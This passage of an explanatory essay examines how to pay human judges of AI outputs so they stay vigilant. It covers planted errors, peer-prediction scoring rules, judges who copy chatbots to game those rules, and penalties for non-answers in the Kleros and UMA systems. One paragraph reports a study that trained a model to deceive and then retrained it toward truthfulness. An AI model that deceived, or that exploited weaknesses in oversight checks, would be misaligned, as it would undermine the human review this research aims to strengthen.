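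This is the closest evidence that planting more errors helps judges catch natural ones, though the contestants judged photographs of cells, not AI outputs. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from money, because adding cancerous test items gave contestants a stronger reason to look for cancer and also led them to expect it more often.

The researchers also found a way to reduce misses without changing the mix of test items. They asked some contestants for the probability that a cell was cancerous, averaged nine people's estimates, and used the test items to correct for the tendency to guess too low. When 20 percent of the test items were cancerous cells, these corrected averages missed about 9 percent of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3 percent of healthy ones. A company collecting labels could do this, but a programmer who has to approve an AI's next command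 can't wait for eight other people's estimates.

Programmers often miss an AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

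The defects weren't rare in this experiment, so rarity doesn't explain all the misses. Skill was part of the problem, since beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they caught the defect. A bonus might have persuaded some of them to spend longer on the other tasks, but it would have helped less where they didn't know what to look for.

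The experiment also suggests that vigilance can fade quickly. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after one of these failures, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds more widely, a planted error in one item out of twenty might keep a judge alert for only the next item or two.

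It is harder to say how often people approve an AI's actions without reading them. The approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission requests is only a maximum, because some of those users will have read the request first. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of AI, people described approving commands without examining them, but the researchers didn't measure how often. The question affects many products, since a survey of 86 deployed AI systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

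Judges who stop paying attention may also lose skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn by dealing with an AI's failures and lose skill when they let it work alone. A more reliable AI gives them fewer failures to learn from, so they have to do more of the work themselves to keep their skills. Planted errors could supply some of this practice if judges learned afterwards which ones they had missed.

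### Problems with planted errors

Planted errors are useful only if looking for them also leads judges to the AI's own errors. If a company plants false citations because they are easy to make, judges will learn to check citations and may have less time to follow the argument. The company will see them catch most of the planted errors and could wrongly conclude that they are catching most of the AI's own. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75 percent of the hidden defects in one task and 8 percent in another, so a company's estimate of its judges' vigilance could depend heavily on which errors it plants.

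The company could use real mistakes that the AI made earlier and that specialists have since identified. Similarly, Yin and colleagues suggest that principals who don't control the AI add tasks it is known to get wrong, but they warn that these tasks may differ from ordinary ones. The company would also have only the mistakes that somebody had already noticed, so the most persuasive ones would be missing.

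Judges may also learn to recognize planted errors. They can compare notes, as with any reused test item, or notice that the errors all come from the same source. They can also ask a chatbot to look for mistakes. Suppose a chatbot finds 80 percent of the planted errors with no effort or expense for the judge. Her own effort then matters only for the other 20 percent, and in the earlier example it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. To restore it, the principal would have to raise the bonus from $10 to $50. Because she would still be paid for everything the chatbot found, the average cost would rise from 25 cents per item to $2.25. The principal can avoid paying for the chatbot's finds by running it first and planting only errors that it misses, but judges may have access to a better chatbot.

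Finally, planted errors can end up in use. In the example where the judge catches half of the errors, the planted errors she misses make up 2.5 percent of all items. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, that is about five times as many as the natural errors she misses. If the principal keeps accurate records of the planted errors, it can remove them before it trains a model on the labels.

Deliberate errors are harder to remove when approval takes effect at once. If a coding agent proposes a harmful command as a test and the user approves it, the software must block the command and replace it with the correct one, as Truebit does with its second answer. Users who judge an AI during their own work might also object to deliberate errors, since they lose time on each one whether or not they catch it. A paid judge can agree to this when she takes the job.

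## Scoring judges against one another

In *peer scoring*, which economists call peer prediction, the principal gives each output to at least two judges and pays each judge according to how her answers relate to the others'. Unlike known-answer questions and planted errors, peer scoring doesn't require the principal to know any of the answers.

In the simplest version, a judge earns a fixed amount whenever she gives the same verdict as a randomly chosen colleague, much as Kleros jurors earn money for voting with the majority. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 chatbot answers contain a persuasive mistake, and each careful judge catches a random 40 percent of the mistakes and never rejects a good answer. A judge who finds a mistake earns more by approving the answer anyway, because her colleague has probably missed it.

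### Paying for what an answer predicts

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes a remedy that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. The principal uses a judge's answer to forecast what her colleague will say, then pays the judge according to how accurate the forecast was.

In the example, the colleague rejects 40 percent of the outputs in which the first judge has found a mistake and about 5 percent of the others. If she reports "reject", the principal therefore forecasts a 40 percent chance that he will reject too. If she reports "approve", it forecasts 5 percent. Suppose it pays her $1 minus the square of the forecast's error:

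| | Colleague rejects | Colleague approves |
|---|---|---|
| She reports "reject" | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| She reports "approve" | $0.10 | $1.00 |

A judge who has found a mistake expects 0.4 × $0.64 + 0.6 × $0.84 = $0.76 for rejecting the output and $0.64 for approving it. The honest answer now pays more, even though she expects her colleague to disagree.

To make these forecasts, the principal must already know how judges' answers are related. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning this over many rounds. Payments start with a wide safety margin, so that honesty is the best choice even while the estimates are rough, and the margin shrinks as reports accumulate. The principal's extra cost per round, compared with what it would pay if it knew everything from the start, roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. These results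 come from proofs and simulations, and assume that judges care only about their pay in the current round.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gets the missing information from the judges. Each judge gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns more if her answer proves more common than the group predicted, and extra for predicting accurately. The score for an answer is

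ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose 30 percent of judges find a mistake in an output and reject it, but the typical prediction was that 15 percent would reject it. Those who rejected it score ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, which is higher than the ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 scored by the majority who missed the mistake and approved it.

The same comparison can help a principal choose a verdict. Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people think it is Philadelphia. Those who know the correct answer expect to be outnumbered, so it turns out to be more popular than the group predicted. This could be useful with persuasive AI outputs, provided the judges who see through them realize others won't.

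The original truth serum needs a large group to answer each question, but a labelling company might use two or three judges. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, also doubt that platforms will adopt such rules, because asking for predictions complicates the interface and people reason badly about probabilities.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

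Under the forecasting rule, careful judges in the example earn an average of 94 cents per output. If they all approve everything unread, they earn almost exactly $1. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to remove the advantage of approving everything when each judge handles several outputs. A judge gains a point if she and a colleague give the same answer on the same output. She loses a point if her answer on a second output matches his answer on a third. Neither knows in advance which outputs the principal will use for the reward and which for the penalty.

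In the example, two careful judges both approve 872 of every 1,000 outputs and both reject 32, so they agree on 90.4 percent. Each approves 92 percent overall, so their answers on two different outputs agree with probability 0.92² + 0.08², or 85.3 percent.

| | Agreement on the same output | Agreement on different outputs | Score per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges read carefully | 90.4% | 85.3% | 5.1 |
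| One reads and the other approves everything | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A judge who always approves scores zero, whatever her colleague does. A careful judge scores about 0.051 points per output on average, so if careful reading costs her $1 per output, a point must be worth at least $1/0.051, or about $19.50, to cover her effort. Points must be worth more when mistakes are rarer, because careful judges then agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

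The scores also depend heavily on luck. After 100 outputs, a judge who approves everything would still outscore a careful one about one time in five. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several peer-scoring rules on three million peer assessments from online courses. They compared how much the scores varied, because variable scores can seem unfair and make it harder for participants to learn which behavior is rewarded.

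Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works for approving and rejecting, but it can fail when judges use a scale. An answer that one judge rates 6 out of 7 will often get a 7 from another. If both agree to report 7 whenever they think 6 or 7, they match more often and earn more. Shnayder and colleagues prove that judges can't gain this way if, whenever one judge sees a grade as right, a colleague is less likely than usual to choose any other grade. They checked this condition on 325,523 assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

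They therefore propose the *correlated agreement* rule, which redefines agreement. For each pair of grades *a* and *b*, the principal calculates

Δ(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*, *b*) − P(*a*) · P(*b*).

The first term is the probability that two judges give these grades to the same output, and the product is the probability that they give them to different outputs. The rule counts *a* and *b* as agreeing if Δ is positive. A 6 and a 7 would probably count as agreement already, so judges would gain nothing by merging them. If there are only two possible answers and judges tend to agree, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

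Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies earns judges more than all of them being honest, and that judges earn strictly less if any of them answers without looking at the output. They call this property *informed truthfulness*. Other strategies can still pay as much as honesty if they depend partly on what the judge saw, so a judge might lose nothing by reporting neighbouring grades as the same. The proof assumes that judges can learn about an output only by examining it properly.

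### Honesty is one equilibrium among several

Under the correlated agreement rule, no equilibrium pays judges more than honesty. Approving everything is still an equilibrium, because a judge who reads the outputs while everyone else approves them all still scores zero. Judges would also earn as much as honest ones if they all reversed their answers, but Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely because it takes coordination and pays no more than honesty.

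Rules that compare two judges on a single output do worse. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that, with two possible answers, these rules always have an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Early designers hoped people would be honest anyway, because honesty is a natural focal point.

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this hope in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. In each round of a game, every player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house. Players knew that half of the houses gave M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other half 70 percent. Each player told a clown which candy she had received, and the clown paid her according to how her claim compared with the others'. Players couldn't talk but could see a summary of earlier claims. Most games lasted 20 rounds, and a player's bonus was her average payment per round.

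| Payment rule | Expected pay if all were honest | Actual average pay | What happened by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears | $0.91 | $1.13 | In about 46% of games, everyone always claimed M&M's |
| $1.50 for any match | $0.98 | $1.05 | In 36% of games, everyone always claimed gummy bears |
| Four players, with a reason to deviate if all claims are the same | $0.90 | $0.87 | No game settled on honesty |
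| Four players, with 15 cents each if all claims are the same | $0.50 | $0.57 | No game settled on honesty |
| A flat 90 cents per round | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Players settled on honesty in at most 5 percent of games under either of the first two rules. Some players in the second group said afterwards that they had deliberately converged on gummy bears because those were slightly more common. The third and fourth rules made coordination harder or less profitable, and most players stopped coordinating but didn't become honest. Players were by far the most honest under flat pay, even though it gave them no reason to be.

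This doesn't show that flat pay would work for judging AI outputs. Players could see their candy without effort, so lying saved them no work, whereas a judge on flat pay saves time by skimming. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer scoring may suit cases where honesty takes much more effort than strategic answering better. The instructions also told players that false claims were acceptable. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, which a real principal would want to advertise.

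Other evidence is more favourable. Shnayder and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, perhaps because the many possible answers made it harder to coordinate. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the Bayesian truth serum than a control group did. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that, with two possible answers, certain learning algorithms converge on honesty under the correlated agreement rule. Gao and colleagues tested a different rule, so their results don't contradict the proof, but people may not learn as those algorithms do.

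### When judges ask the same chatbot

Correlated agreement removes the reward for approving everything, but it still rewards judges who agree for the wrong reasons. If they all reject long answers and approve short ones, they will agree much more often on the same output than on different ones. Length is a *cheap signal*, meaning information that many judges could share and obtain with almost no effort.

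*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under several peer-scoring rules, judges who coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe can earn more than honest ones. The paper compares these rules with a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks some of the answers and judges receive a flat fee for the rest. Adding checks to the peer-scoring rules can ensure that honesty pays more than coordination, but this takes at least as many checks as the simpler scheme needs to make honesty each judge's best choice whatever the others do. This is because the checks have to outweigh what coordinated judges gain on all the unchecked outputs. A principal that can obtain some reliable checks may therefore do better without peer scoring.

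A chatbot's answers are a much better low-effort signal than length. Suppose a chatbot catches 40 percent of the mistakes in the earlier example, as a careful judge does, and the mistakes it misses are no more likely than others to fool people. A judge who copies it agrees with her careful colleagues as often as another careful judge would, so she scores 5.1 points per 100 outputs without reading anything. If both judges copy the chatbot and it gives them the same answers, they agree on every output and score 14.7, nearly three times as much as careful judges. Making each point worth more doesn't help, because copiers' earnings rise at least as fast as careful judges' earnings.

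In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that as many as 40 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as evidence of the threat to labelled data. But the estimate is three years old and comes from a writing task, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing, so it doesn't show how many workers copy a model's answer when they only have to choose between two options. Copying is also harder to detect in such choices, because they leave no text to examine.

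Zhang and colleagues propose to stop paying judges for information that a chatbot could have supplied. The principal has a language model label the outputs, then sorts them into groups according to the model's label. It applies the correlated agreement rule within each group. A judge gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on one output and loses a point if her answer also agrees with his answer on another output to which the model gave the same label. In place of the earlier formula, the principal uses

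Δ(*a*, *b* | *z*) = P(*a*, *b* | *z*) − P(*a* | *z*) · P(*b* | *z*),

where *z* is the model's label.

In the example, the model rejects 80 of every 1,000 outputs and approves 920. A judge who copies it gives the same answer for every output in a group, so she agrees with her colleague as often on different outputs as on the same one, and scores zero. The 920 approved outputs still contain 120 mistakes. Careful judges each find 48 of these, and because they sometimes find the same ones, they earn an average of 3.3 points per 100 outputs. Copying no longer pays, but a point must now be worth about $30 to cover $1 worth of effort, up from $19.50.

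This calculation assumes that the copier's chatbot always gives the same answers as the principal's. In practice judges may use a different model, and even the same model can answer differently when asked twice. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider two sets of assumptions.

Under the stronger set of assumptions, a principal that knows its own model's label learns almost nothing more from a copier's label about the truth or about what another copier will say. If this holds, no form of cheating pays much more than honesty. The weaker assumption is that, within the groups, two careful judges' answers are more closely related than a copier's are to a careful judge's or to another copier's. If it holds, honesty pays better than judging some outputs honestly and copying or guessing on the rest. Subtler strategies might still pay more, such as reading an output and rejecting it if either the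 judge or the chatbot finds a fault.

To test these assumptions, the researchers used existing human labels and generated labels with five language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. One dataset contained 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each rated by two ordinary labellers and two experts. The stronger assumptions generally failed, because a model's labels were still related to human labels and to each other within the groups. The weaker one generally held when the copiers and the principal used the same model. In one comparison, GPT-4's labels were initially more closely related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other. Once the researchers grouped the outputs by another set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels were clearly more closely related.

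The researchers then replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They scored everyone under different rules and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen human would outscore a randomly chosen cheater. That chance would be 0.5 under a useless rule and 1 under a perfect one.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned rule |
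|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The conditioned rule made a large difference only for the chatbot answers, where it was also much more reliable across mixtures of cheaters. In the worst tenth of mixtures, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than guessing, while the conditioned rule scored 0.77 or less. Labelling half the outputs with the model was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. If the principal doesn't know which model cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a judge's score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

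These results show how well the scores detect cheaters, not whether they motivate judges, because nobody's pay depended on the scores and the simulated cheaters didn't adapt to the rule. The researchers also treated all the original labels as honest, although some of the workers who provided them may have cheated. Even at 0.85, a cheater outscores a human about 15 percent of the time, so the score alone is a poor reason to withhold somebody's pay.

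### When the model judges as well as people

The conditioned rule pays judges for finding mistakes the model missed. In the example, the rule still works when the model catches 40 percent of the mistakes, the same share as a careful judge, because the model and the judge miss different ones. As the model improves, it leaves fewer mistakes for careful judges to agree on.

| Share of mistakes the model catches | Careful judge's score per 100 outputs | Value of a point needed to cover $1 of effort |
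|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.3 | $30 |
| 60% | 2.3 | $43 |
| 80% | 1.2 | $82 |
| 95% | 0.3 | $316 |
| 100% | 0 | No value is enough |

The rule can fail much earlier if the mistakes that are easy for people to catch are also easy for the model to catch. If the model in the example caught every mistake that people can catch, judges would find none in the outputs it approved, and careful reading would score zero even if the model still missed many other mistakes.

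If the model is better than people, the rule can also reward human errors. Suppose the model is always right, but people tend to reject good answers that contain unfamiliar terms. Judges will then agree in rejecting those answers among the outputs the model approves, and the rule will pay them for their shared mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reward incorrect agreement if models became much better than people, and recommend it for tasks on which human judgment is still the standard. A principal without ground truth may struggle to tell when that is no longer true of a task.

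In the example, a judge who reads carefully and also rejects whatever the chatbot rejects would catch 64 percent of the mistakes instead of 40 percent. The conditioned rule would pay her no more for this, because the principal already has the chatbot's labels. That is reasonable if the principal combines those labels with hers, but not if the principal relies on her verdict alone.

### When honest judges have different tastes

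When a developer wants to know which answers people prefer, human judgment is the standard almost by definition, but peer scoring has other problems. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of people prefer one answer in each pair, two honest judges agree 58 percent of the time. Across different pairs they agree 50 percent of the time if the order of the answers is random, so correlated agreement gives them 8 points per 100 pairs. A judge who ignores her own taste and always picks the popular answer scores 20. A judge who honestly prefers the unpopular answer every time scores −20 and could earn 20 by reversing all her answers. The proof that honesty pays best doesn't cover these judges, because it assumes that a judge's own opinion is her only clue to other people's.

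Conditioning on a language model's labels can make this worse. If the model always identifies the popular answer, honest judges agree 58 percent of the time on the same pair and 58 percent of the time on different pairs that the model labels the same way. They score zero, even though the developer can still learn from their labels how many people disagree with the majority. With real preferences, honest judges can score above zero, because some pairs divide people more evenly than others and models don't always identify the favourite.

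Manyika and colleagues designed *Acyclic Peer Agreement* for preference labels, using the same assumptions about judges that developers make when they fit reward models. They want it to have three properties, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. If the first means that answering without reading is never an equilibrium, the scheme would go further than correlated agreement. It would also have to avoid an earlier result, cited by Shnayder and colleagues, that peer scoring always has an uninformative equilibrium. Manyika and colleagues announced the scheme in 2025 without proving that it has these properties, so it is closer to a research plan than a tested payment rule.

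*Carrot and Stick* (2024) relies on the tendency of preferences to be consistent. Suppose a judge compares answers A and B to a prompt, while one colleague compares C with B and another compares C with A. If she chooses A, she gains a point if the first colleague prefers C to B and loses a point if the second prefers C to A. If A is more popular than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. For example, if C beats B 60 percent of the time and A 45 percent of the time, choosing A gains her 0.15 points on average and choosing B loses her 0.15. Each judge needs to compare only one pair, but the company needs at least three answers to every prompt. Preferences also may not be consistent in this way if people value different things in different comparisons.

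Other companies might ask judges to rank several answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that pays each judge according to how closely her ranking matches that of another judge chosen at random. Kendall's tau measures the match as the share of pairs of answers that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two judges rank four answers and disagree about one of the six possible pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The researchers wanted a rule under which judges honestly reduce a detailed opinion to a ranking, and tested it on artificial data and people's rankings of sushi. Judges who all ranked answers by length would still get the highest score, because their rankings would match.

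### Blockchain checks and written reviews

Zhao and colleagues combine peer scoring with a version of planted errors for blockchain verifiers. In their *capture-the-flag* scheme, the system inserts several kinds of marker, or flags, at known rates. Verifiers report which flag they found, if any, and are paid according to how their reports compare, so no trusted party has to say which report is right. Ordinary peer-scoring rules can fail here because those that use logarithms produce payments that grow without limit as the rate of cheating approaches zero.

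Zhao and colleagues prove that, if the other verifiers are honest, an honest verifier at least covers her costs and one who doesn't check cannot profit. They also show how to make the scheme withstand some collusion. A company that plants errors in its own AI's outputs has less use for the scheme, because it already knows the answers and can score judges against them. It is more useful if judges don't trust the company to keep an honest answer key.

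Peer scoring also works with text in principle. Lu and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely one person's review is, before and after the model sees another person's review of the same item. The more a review improves the prediction, the more its author earns. In a second version, the model sees a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, before the improvement is measured, so a reviewer who merely restates the abstract earns little. Before scoring, a language model also rewrites the reviews in a standard style, which makes it harder to earn money by imitating how other reviewers write.

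The researchers tested both versions on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The version that used the abstract penalized AI reviews more heavily. A company could score the written justifications of people who rate chatbot answers in the same way, but nobody in this study was paid according to the scores or tried to exploit them. Lu and colleagues also say their work would be largely unnecessary if AI reviews became better than careful human ones.

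*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies similar scores to AI systems instead of human judges. One model answers a question, and a separate model estimates how much that answer helps it predict another model's answer. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to deceive and then retrained it to favour answers with high scores. Retraining restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even when the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. The result is promising for training AI systems, but it doesn't show that peer scoring would motivate people, because retraining changes a model's behaviour directly, while a human judge has to decide that reading is worth the effort.

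## Deadlines and penalties for not answering

The payment rules discussed so far score the answers judges give, but some answers arrive late or never. Nobody may accept the case, or a judge may accept it and then put it off, or read it and be unable to decide.

If nobody accepts a case, the principal can raise the fee or pay people to be available. If a judge is stalling, the principal can set a deadline and pay her a bonus for meeting it or charge her for missing it. None of that helps a judge who can't decide. She needs more evidence, more time or a way to say that she doesn't know. The principal may not know which problem it has, because it sees only that the case has no answer.

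Waiting for several judges makes delays worse. Suppose a company needs three verdicts on an output, and each judge answers within an hour 80 percent of the time. If it asks three judges, it gets all three verdicts within the hour only 51 percent of the time. If it asks five and uses the first three answers, that rises to 94 percent, but it pays two more fees. Paying only the first three to answer would save those fees but give judges a reason to rush.

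### Silence or a guess

Suppose a judge has read a case and can't decide. The principal pays *f* for any answer and *b* more if it matches the verdict, and takes *d* from her deposit if it doesn't. A guess matches with probability *r*, and the penalty for silence is *m*. Her expected payoffs are

guess: *f* + *r* · *b* − (1 − *r*) · *d*

silence: −*m*

She guesses whenever

*f* + *r* · *b* − (1 − *r*) · *d* > −*m*.

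For example, suppose *f* is $0, *b* is $8 and *d* is $12. A careful judge who matches the verdict 85 percent of the time receives $5 per case on average, which just covers $5 worth of effort. An undecided judge with a 50 percent chance of matching loses $2 on average by guessing, so she stays silent if the penalty for silence is less than $2 and guesses if it is more. But if one answer matches the verdict 95 percent of the time, she earns $7 on average by giving that answer, so she guesses even if silence carries no penalty.

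A small penalty can still be useful, because some judges could reach a verdict but find that the case takes more work than they expected. With the same payments and *r* at 0.5, a judge's best choice depends on the work and the penalty:

| Penalty for silence | Case takes $6 worth of effort | Case takes $8 worth of effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| $1.50 | Read carefully | Stay silent |
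| $3 | Read carefully | Guess |

With the $1.50 penalty, the judge evaluates the easier case properly and leaves the harder one unanswered, which the principal can see. The $3 penalty gets answers to both, but one is a random guess. To prevent guessing, the principal has to keep the penalty for not answering below the judge's expected loss from a guess. When one answer nearly always wins, guessing it usually makes money, so no penalty is low enough to prevent guessing.

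An uninformed answer can do more harm than a missing one. If two careful judges are each right 90 percent of the time and a third flips a coin, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, no better than one careful judge. If the third judge stayed silent and the company replaced her with another careful judge, the majority would be right 97 percent of the time.

When judges have to guess about an AI output, their best guess is usually to approve it. Suppose 5 percent of all outputs are faulty, but 25 percent of the ones judges can't understand are faulty. A judge under pressure to answer will approve the confusing outputs, including the quarter that are faulty, and the company will record them all as checked.

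### What absent voters lose

Each Kleros court gives jurors a deadline for voting. According to Kleros, a juror who misses it gets no fee and loses some of her staked tokens. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) explain in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* that any juror who doesn't choose the winning option loses her deposit.

A juror who doesn't vote hasn't chosen the winning option either, so *m* equals *d*. The condition for guessing then becomes *f* + *r*(*b* + *d*) > 0, which holds whenever a guess has any chance of winning. A Kleros juror therefore does better by guessing than by not voting, however little she understands the case, unless the small effort of voting deters her.

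Courts with hidden votes set a second deadline, for revealing the vote, and penalize jurors who miss that one too. Otherwise a juror could watch the others reveal their votes, see that hers had lost and keep it hidden to save her deposit.

UMA is a blockchain system whose token holders vote on disputed facts, such as the outcome of a bet on the prediction market Polymarket. UMA expects everyone who has staked tokens to vote on every dispute, whereas Kleros draws a few jurors for each case. According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters have 24 hours to submit a hidden vote and another 24 to reveal it. A voter loses 0.1 percent of her stake for each vote she misses, the same as for a wrong one, and the lost tokens go to those who voted with the majority.

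UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains how its designers chose that figure. Everyone who stakes tokens earns a regular reward, and the designers wanted the penalties to roughly cancel that reward for someone who never votes. If the reward is 17 percent a year, she breaks even after missing about 170 votes. In a year with only 50 votes, she would still make a good return without voting.

The penalty is also tiny for small holders. In one round in June 2026, while voting was still open, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed that 332 voters had submitted votes worth 6.42 million tokens. Seventeen of them held 94 percent of those tokens. The other 315 held about 1,300 each on average, so missing a vote would have cost a typical small voter little more than one token. A voter with so little at stake has little reason to spend an evening on a dispute, though she might vote for whatever seems popular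 in UMA's public discussion channel.

Turnout measured in tokens appears to be high. Voters revealed 19.2 million tokens in a round in May, and Betmoar put the total stake at 19.8 million in June, so nearly every staked token voted in the May round if the stake was similar in both months. But according to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, about 18 to 20 million tokens were already voting on each dispute before UMA began to penalize absence in 2023. The penalty may have done more to discourage idle holders from staking than to add votes, although one round is too little evidence to tell.

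Turnout can also be high when few people have studied the case. A Wall Street Journal investigation, reported by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets.

UMA voters can delay a verdict by not voting, because an answer needs votes from 65 percent of all staked tokens to win. If holders of 30 percent of the tokens don't vote, holders of 93 percent of the rest have to agree. If no answer reaches the threshold, the question goes to another two-day round. When UMA introduced these rules, it allowed a question to be deleted after four failed rounds, so that voters could get rid of spam by ignoring it.

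UMA's documents conflict on whether to penalize voters in votes on changes to its own rules. *DVM 2.0* exempts these votes from all penalties. The *FAQs* exempt voters who are outvoted, so that people can express their opinions without losing money, but not those who fail to vote. The rule in the *FAQs* might suit preference labels, since it wouldn't punish unusual tastes, but a judge could avoid the penalty for not answering by clicking at random.

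### A paid "cannot tell"

A principal could instead let judges answer "cannot tell" and pay them *s* for it. An undecided judge will choose this answer if *s* is more than she expects to make by guessing. In the earlier example, she loses $2 on average by guessing when her chance of matching is 50 percent, so she would choose "cannot tell" even if it paid nothing. But if one answer wins 95 percent of the time, she can expect to make $7 by guessing that answer, so *s* would have to be more than $7.

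Paying judges for answering "cannot tell" is a problem because anybody can claim to be undecided. In the first example, a careful judge's $5 only just covers her effort. If "cannot tell" paid $1, she would do better choosing it for every case without reading. To keep her working, the principal would have to raise what she earns from careful verdicts by at least $1 per case. Shah and Zhou's skip option has a similar weakness, since a judge who skips every test question still gets paid.

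The company could limit how often each judge may call a case unclear, or require her to say what information is missing. It could also send these cases to a specialist and pay the judge only if the specialist agrees that they are unclear. Using a specialist costs more, but it directs the specialist to cases that ordinary judges found difficult.

Kleros, an online court system, doesn't let jurors withdraw from a case once the software has drawn them. It argues that if they could, they would abstain from the most complex disputes, and somebody could then sway the result by influencing fewer votes. Jurors can vote "Refuse to Arbitrate", but unlike "cannot tell", this option is only for situations described in a court's guidelines or the policy for the case. In a translation court, for example, jurors might have to refuse if the text is long and the parties haven't said which passages they dispute.

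Lesaege and colleagues explain that the payment rule treats "Refuse to Arbitrate" like any other option, so a juror who chooses it gains only if it wins. Suppose a confused juror thinks it has a 10 percent chance of winning. If a winning vote gains $8 and a losing vote loses $12, she expects to lose $10 by refusing and only $3 by flipping a coin between the parties. Aragon's *Voting* explains that Aragon Court, another blockchain court, told its jurors to choose "Refuse to vote" if the arguments weren't complete or coherent enough for a decision. This option is closer to "cannot tell", but Aragon also scored it like any other.

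UMA has a special answer for claims submitted too early, such as a Super Bowl result reported five minutes before the end of the game. In one round in May 2026, the dashboard showed "Too Early" with 100 percent of the vote on a bet about American tariffs on China. Voters can agree on this answer because they can compare the time of the claim with the time of the event. A company could offer judges a similar answer for AI outputs with a missing file or a broken link. It wouldn't help a judge who is confused by something her colleagues understand.

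### Experiments with referees

Academic journals often struggle to get reviews on time, and some have tested ways to speed them up. Their referees judge research papers and usually work unpaid for the sake of their profession, so they may respond differently to these measures than people who rate chatbot answers for a living.

In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. Referees given only a six-week deadline took a median of about 48 days. A four-week deadline reduced this to about 36 days, although there was no penalty for missing it. Offering $100 for meeting the four-week deadline cut the median to about 28 days. The last group also had six weeks, and the journal told them it would publish how long each referee took. This saved only a couple of days overall, though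 it had more effect on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash.

None of these measures had much effect on the quality of the reviews or on whether referees agreed to write them. When the payments stopped, referees who had been offered money were no slower than those who had only been given the shorter deadline. The shorter deadline, which was the cheapest measure, therefore accounted for most of the gain in speed. That makes sense if the referees were able to judge the papers and had just been putting them off.

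*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, tested paying reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine* without tying the money to a deadline. For about six months in 2023 and 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between ordinary invitations and invitations that offered $250 for a review.

| | $250 offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 414 | 301 |
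| Invitations accepted | 52.7% | 47.8% |
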